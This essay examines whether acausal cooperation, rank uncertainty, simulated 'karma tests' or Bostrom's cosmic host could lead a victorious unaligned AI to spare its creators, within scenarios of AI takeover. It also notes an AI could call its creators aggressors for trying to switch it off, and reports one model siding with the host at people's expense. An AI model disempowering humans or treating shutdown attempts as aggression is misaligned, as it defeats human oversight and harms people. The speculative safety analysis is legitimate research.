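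Distant agents could avoid much of the competition between causes if they rewarded the same behaviour. Suppose a thousand civilisations can each offer a hundredth of a planet. If each rewards a different act, no single offer is enough to save a planet, but if they all reward AIs that spare their creators, their offers add up to ten planets. They cannot meet to choose a cause, so each would have to work out what the others were likely to reward.

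Hofstadter's superrationality offers one way to do this. Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* adapts one of Hofstadter's games, in which 20 people who think alike each choose in private whether to cooperate or defect. Cooperating gives each of the other 19 players $2, and defecting gives the player $5. Each player gets $38 if everyone cooperates but only $5 if everyone defects. Whatever the others choose, a player earns $5 more by defecting, so a CDT agent defects. But a player who treats the choice as evidence about 19 similar minds should cooperate if doing so raises the player's estimate of each one's chance of cooperating by more than 5/38, or about 13 percentage points.

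Oesterheld applies this to agents who will never meet but care about what happens in each other's worlds. Imagine someone who cares only about reducing suffering and lives in a world with hardly any left. This person could reduce suffering by one unit, or do 100 units of good by the standards of agents who value art, science or happy lives. In another world, an art lover has run out of ways to make things more interesting but could easily relieve a lot of suffering. If the two reason alike, each should help the other's cause, because doing so makes it more likely that the other does too.

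This idea is now usually called evidential cooperation in large worlds. It differs from the schemes for rewarding AIs because nobody has to predict a particular AI or check whether it spared anyone. An AI that spared its creators for this reason would be treating its own choice as evidence about what similar agents do. For two agents in a prisoner's dilemma, Oesterheld derives the condition

b_other > b_own / (P(C | C) − P(C | D)),

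where b_own is what an agent gives up by cooperating, b_other is what it receives if the other cooperates, and the bracket is how much more likely the other is to cooperate if the agent does. If each is 80 per cent likely to do whatever the other does, the bracket is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and the benefit must be at least five-thirds of the sacrifice. This is the sparing inequality again, with similarity between agents doing the work that prediction did before.

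That similarity may be hard to find. The explainer *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs* uses "acausal influence" to mean whatever makes a near-copy more likely to cooperate when you do, and treats it as a property of particular decisions rather than of agents. This influence weakens as the agents become less alike. A paperclip AI deciding what to do with its makers may have few close counterparts among civilisations that never lost control of an AI.

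### Whose values count

Oesterheld thinks that cooperators should all maximise the same weighted sum of their utility functions,

Σ wᵢuᵢ,

with the weights wᵢ chosen so that everyone gains equally from the compromise. To be part of it, agents must care about the state of the world, including the regions where other cooperators live. Others must be able to work out what they value and have the power to promote it, and everybody must end up better off than without the compromise.

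Defeated humans have nothing to offer the AI, so they can't take part in an ordinary acausal trade. Oesterheld's scheme is less strict, because the agents you help need not be the ones who help you. His example is Luca, who cares only about conscious beings and believes that no computer could be conscious. Luca thinks some universes are purely computational, so nothing their inhabitants do in those universes matters to him. Oesterheld still thinks Luca should promote their values if he can do so easily, because this makes it more likely that agents Luca cannot help will promote Luca's values.

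Oesterheld would exclude only agents who do not cooperate in this way themselves. Cooperators know that this rule won't affect them, so nobody who matters to the scheme has a reason to object. Stricter rules are risky, because an agent that looks for excuses to exclude others should expect similar agents to do the same to it. Most people have never considered cooperating with other universes, so an AI could exclude its creators under Oesterheld's rule without excluding itself.

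The creators might still benefit if cooperators elsewhere want them to live. But the compromise gives weight to values rather than people, so an AI could satisfy many human values without sparing any particular human. For example, it might fill a distant galaxy with happy beings who make art, while using Earth to build probes. For the AI to spare Earth, enough powerful cooperators would have to care specifically about existing creators.

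### Not knowing one's own rank

Another argument gives an AI a more selfish reason to be merciful. However strong the AI is, a stronger agent may exist, and the AI would want that agent to spare the weak. Oesterheld illustrates this with a long list of players who think alike. Each can keep $2 or give $5 to the next player on the list. Players who don't know their positions should give, because there is probably an earlier player who will make the same choice.

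If the players know their positions, cooperation can collapse. Player 1 has nobody above, so keeps the $2. Player 2 can work this out, expects nothing and also keeps the $2, and so on down the list. Oesterheld points out that updateless players would still give. He also suggests that civilisations might hide from one another partly to keep everyone uncertain about who is strongest. In his example, an advanced civilisation discovers a primitive one that cannot defend itself, and its advisers recommend taking everything. Its leader has a reason to refuse if other leaders, some of them stronger, face the same choice and reason the same way.

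A 2024 forum post applies this idea to superintelligence under the name "super-cooperation". Its author argues that in a universe almost 14 billion years old, a new AI would be reckless to assume that it will never meet a stronger agent, because one such enemy would be enough to destroy it. The AI should therefore join an alliance whose members protect the weak. It doesn't have to contact them first, because any agent can work out the alliance's rules and follow them. When a stronger member arrives, it will recognise the AI as an ally. If that member judges the AI by its record, the only acausal part of the scheme is that the AI follows the rules before knowing whether anybody else does.

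One commenter answered with a fable in which a lion tells some gazelles that cooperation is optimal, so they should hand over their least popular member and spare everyone the chase. The author replied that the gazelles could refuse such a deal, and that there are dragons that can kill lions. The commenter responded that the lion sees no dragons. Some lions may believe in them anyway, but the others will eat more gazelles and have more cubs. This is a serious objection if AIs compete with each other, because an AI that pauses to protect its creators may lose territory to one that does not. The author admitted it was unclear which would expand faster, and suggested that the alliance concentrate on growth and defence at first and keep weak civilisations on small protected "islands".

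Commenters also objected that an AI that knew it was the strongest would have no reason to join, and that weaker AIs could anticipate this, so the alliance might unravel like Oesterheld's list. In a comment on *Acausal normalcy*, a post about norms between agents who have no contact, another writer expected agents to become steadily less interested in cooperation as their power rises. The writer thought agents' uncertainty about their rank would weaken this effect, as would norms of pride and honour that lead agents to punish wrongdoers even at a loss to themselves.

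An AI could also set a minimum level of power for the alliance, just below its own. It would then owe humans nothing and still expect help from stronger agents. The author replies that stronger AIs could set the minimum above that AI's level, so everyone is safer without a minimum. This resembles Oesterheld's warning about strict rules of exclusion. But the reply assumes that agents far more powerful than the AI would see its treatment of humans as the same kind of choice as their treatment of the AI.

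There is a further difficulty for an AI that just wants paperclips. Let m be the chance that it ends up at the mercy of a stronger agent, and d how much its own mercy raises the chance that this agent is merciful. If being spared is worth v planets to it, and sparing its creators means giving up c planets, mercy pays when

m × d × v > c.

Suppose the norm is to leave one planet to the weak. The AI gives up a planet and, if it is ever defeated, gets to keep one. With linear values, v and c are both 1, so m × d would have to exceed 1, which is impossible. A more generous norm doesn't help, because it raises v and c equally. The players on Oesterheld's list do better because a gift is worth more to the recipient than to the giver.

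Mercy has that property only for some AIs. An AI that values its own survival as much as a million planets would need m × d to be just over one in a million. Uncertainty about its rank therefore gives an AI a reason for mercy mainly if it cares about surviving or has diminishing returns to resources, and gives the AI in the stock example very little reason.

### Simulating an AI that thinks it has won for good

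An AI might work out that humans lose to machines in every branch, and conclude that nobody can reward it. *Karma Tests in Logical Counterfactual Simulations* proposes a way to keep it from being certain of this. Successful civilisations would simulate worlds in which logic itself seems different. They can edit the inhabitants' minds so that false reasoning always appears to check out, even though they cannot make 2 + 2 equal 5. In particular, they would change what the post calls "Kingmaker Logic", the facts, such as how hard it is to align an AI, that determine which kinds of agents end up ruling a universe.

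In one example, a cabal of old ladies rules a world where magic seems to follow from mathematics. If they torture people, the simulators replace the victims with actors and take the real victims out of the simulation. After a few years, the simulators bring the ladies out too and explain that magic does not exist. Those who were kind to weaker beings receive far more resources than the others. The simulators do not punish the others severely, because they might be in a test themselves.

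An AI that believes it is supreme would then have to consider that it might be wrong in the same way. Under the proposal, it would devote only a billionth of its universe to kindness, or about two trillion stars.

One commenter replied that a few humans running odd simulations would be poor evidence about what happens elsewhere, and that a powerful civilisation with no alignment problem would have no reason to run any. The commenter also doubted that people would ever understand a superintelligence well enough to deceive every part of it. The author answered that a remote possibility was enough, and that anyone who feared losing a conflict completely would have a motive to run such simulations. The subjects could be much less intelligent than a superintelligence, and if one saw through the deception, the simulators could rewind its thoughts and edit them.

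Matolcsi's objection, in the comments on *Karma Tests in Logical Counterfactual Simulations*, is harder to answer. If an AI cannot trust logic, it cannot guess what its simulators want. They might be crystal people who reward AIs for not breaking rocks, or they might want it to create new beings instead of sparing existing ones. The author suggested being kind to all weaker agents, since the universe has room for humans, octopuses and insects. Matolcsi replied that there isn't enough room once "agent" and "existing" become vague. The AI could ordinarily favour the simplest guesses, but it can't assume that simplicity is a good guide in a world with different mathematics, or that cruelty is rare there, because its rulers need not have evolved. He thought such trades were worth trying eventually but saw a decent chance that they "basically won't work at all".

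The author had also worked on a narrower version, in which simulators change only AIs' apparent odds of defeating their makers and directly reward those that share with humans. This is more promising because it leaves the AI's other reasoning intact. But it gives up the general norm and relies on somebody wanting to save humans in particular.

### The cosmic host

In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) takes a broader view of how such norms might arise. He uses "cosmic host" to mean whatever entities have the preferences and agreements that dominate at the largest scale, which might be advanced civilisations, superintelligences, simulators or gods. He thinks a host probably exists because it could do so in several independent ways, for example if the universe is very large, if there is a multiverse or if we are in a simulation.

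The host may care about places it does not control. Suppose A and B are members and a young civilisation lies beyond the reach of both. Even if A has no interest in that civilisation, A may want it to behave well because B will predict its behaviour and treat A accordingly. Many such links could give members with quite different goals a reason to support the same rules. Bostrom also suggests that advanced societies might come to want similar things as they develop.

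He argues that we would have reason to build a superintelligence that is a "good cosmic citizen", meaning one that cooperates with the host and respects its norms. Part of the reason is self-interest, but he also compares a new civilisation to someone sharing a train's sleeping compartment with passengers who all want the window open. That person should consider their wishes even if strong enough to shut the window.

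None of this implies that the host would protect an AI's creators. Bostrom leaves open how the norms would weigh different interests. They might give equal weight to each person, each civilisation, or each joule of available energy. Eight billion humans might count for something if the weighting went by population, but hardly at all if it went by energy. The host may care more about the new AI than about the people who built it, because the AI could be a useful partner. Bostrom thinks the host might care most about whether the AI is cooperative, which could depend on the AI's decision theory and on whether limited resources would satisfy it. He also warns that some selfish reasons to follow the norms depend on uncertainty, which a better-informed civilisation may lose. An AI that learned its own rank would lose that uncertainty.

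A critic writing in 2026 identified five assumptions behind the paper, each depending on the ones before it. Advanced civilisations must be rational in some recognisable sense. They must be able to coordinate over enormous distances and have stable preferences about the wider universe. Some of those preferences must give us moral or prudential reasons to act, and a superintelligence must be able to discover what they are. If each assumption had an even chance of being true given the previous ones, the chance that all five are true would be about 3 per cent. To protect humans, the norms would also have to cover the treatment of creators.

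The critic doubts that alien minds would reason as we do, since octopuses and dolphins solve problems well without anything like human technology. Even rational civilisations might stay out of each other's affairs, hide from potential enemies, or sleep for billions of years until a colder universe lets them compute more efficiently. The critic also distinguishes a norm from domination, in which weak agents follow a rule only because a stronger one can easily impose it. Such a rule gives the stronger agent no reason to follow it in return.

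The same critic ran some early tests on language models that have since been superseded. In one, models playing philosophers amended a set of principles for AI behaviour, and another model combined their amendments into two constitutions, one assuming a 10 per cent chance that the cosmic host exists and the other 90 per cent. The critic then gave models 30 moral dilemmas, each with one answer favouring human welfare, one favouring less suffering and one favouring the host. GPT-5.1 generally chose to reduce suffering, and Claude Opus 4.5 strongly favoured humans, whichever constitution it had. Gemini 3 Pro was the easiest to influence and sided with the host more often under the 90 per cent constitution. The version that changed behaviour most drew explicitly on evidential cooperation.

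The critic warns that these tendencies could be artefacts of how models handle long documents and stories. The models were also answering fictional dilemmas, with nothing of their own at stake. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that an AI that takes a cosmic host seriously will be kinder to humans. The one model that readily changed its answers shifted towards siding with the host, sometimes when that meant sacrificing people.

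### Three rules that strangers might choose

To reward the same behaviour without communicating, distant agents need a rule that each expects the others to choose. People often manage this with conventions, such as driving on the right, but Oesterheld points out that no such conventions exist between universes. Small practical advantages can help agents settle on a rule instead. When somebody asks for a window to be opened, the person nearest to it usually gets up. A rule about sparing creators has a similar advantage, because the AI that defeated them is often the only agent able to spare them.

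| Rule | Who benefits | What the AI gives up | What strangers might disagree about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spare your creators | The civilisation that built the AI | Probably under a billionth of its resources | Whether "creators" means a company, a species or an earlier AI |
| Spare the weak | Every weaker being | Anything from very little to most of its universe | Which beings count and how much each should get |
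| Keep a copy | Anyone the AI can scan | Less than a trillionth of its resources for human brain scans | How much detail to keep and whether to run the copies |

A rule to spare one's creators is the easiest to apply to humans, since every AI has makers and those makers are relatively few. But agents that nobody built have no creators to spare, so they may not think of the rule. An AI that plans to build more powerful successors might find the rule appealing, because it will soon be a creator too. If it can align those successors, however, it has little need for the rule's protection.

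A norm of sparing the weak applies to nearly everyone, which makes it a natural choice for agents who don't know their rank. But its scope is a problem, because an AI that owed something to every insect on every planet could give up far more than one that owed something only to its makers. Agents would also have to agree on what counts as mistreatment. Under a different forum proposal, agents would refuse to cooperate with anyone who had ever attacked a non-aggressor, and a commenter asked why they would settle on that test rather than another. An AI could also argue that its creators were the aggressors, because they had tried to switch it off.

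Keeping a copy is probably the easiest rule for very different agents to accept. It takes almost no resources and leaves open what to do with the copies later, so it suits an AI that doesn't know what others will want. The critic of the cosmic host paper proposed a related principle, that agents in a large universe should avoid irreversible losses. But the rule of keeping a copy also gives humans the least, because an AI could follow it while everyone on Earth died.

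Matolcsi would start with deals among a much smaller group, the humans and AIs that won in branches that have split off since ChatGPT's release in 2022. Because they share almost all of their history, they could guess fairly well what the others want and agree on something as specific as sparing humans. They could then deal together with older branches, and eventually with more alien worlds. He credits much of this idea to a conversation with the researcher Richard Ngo. The plan doesn't need a general norm at the start, but the first group has to include enough branches in which humans won. If Soares is right that nearly all such recent branches share the same fate, the group may include hardly any, and the AI would have to look to strangers who are much less likely to have chosen a rule that keeps people alive.
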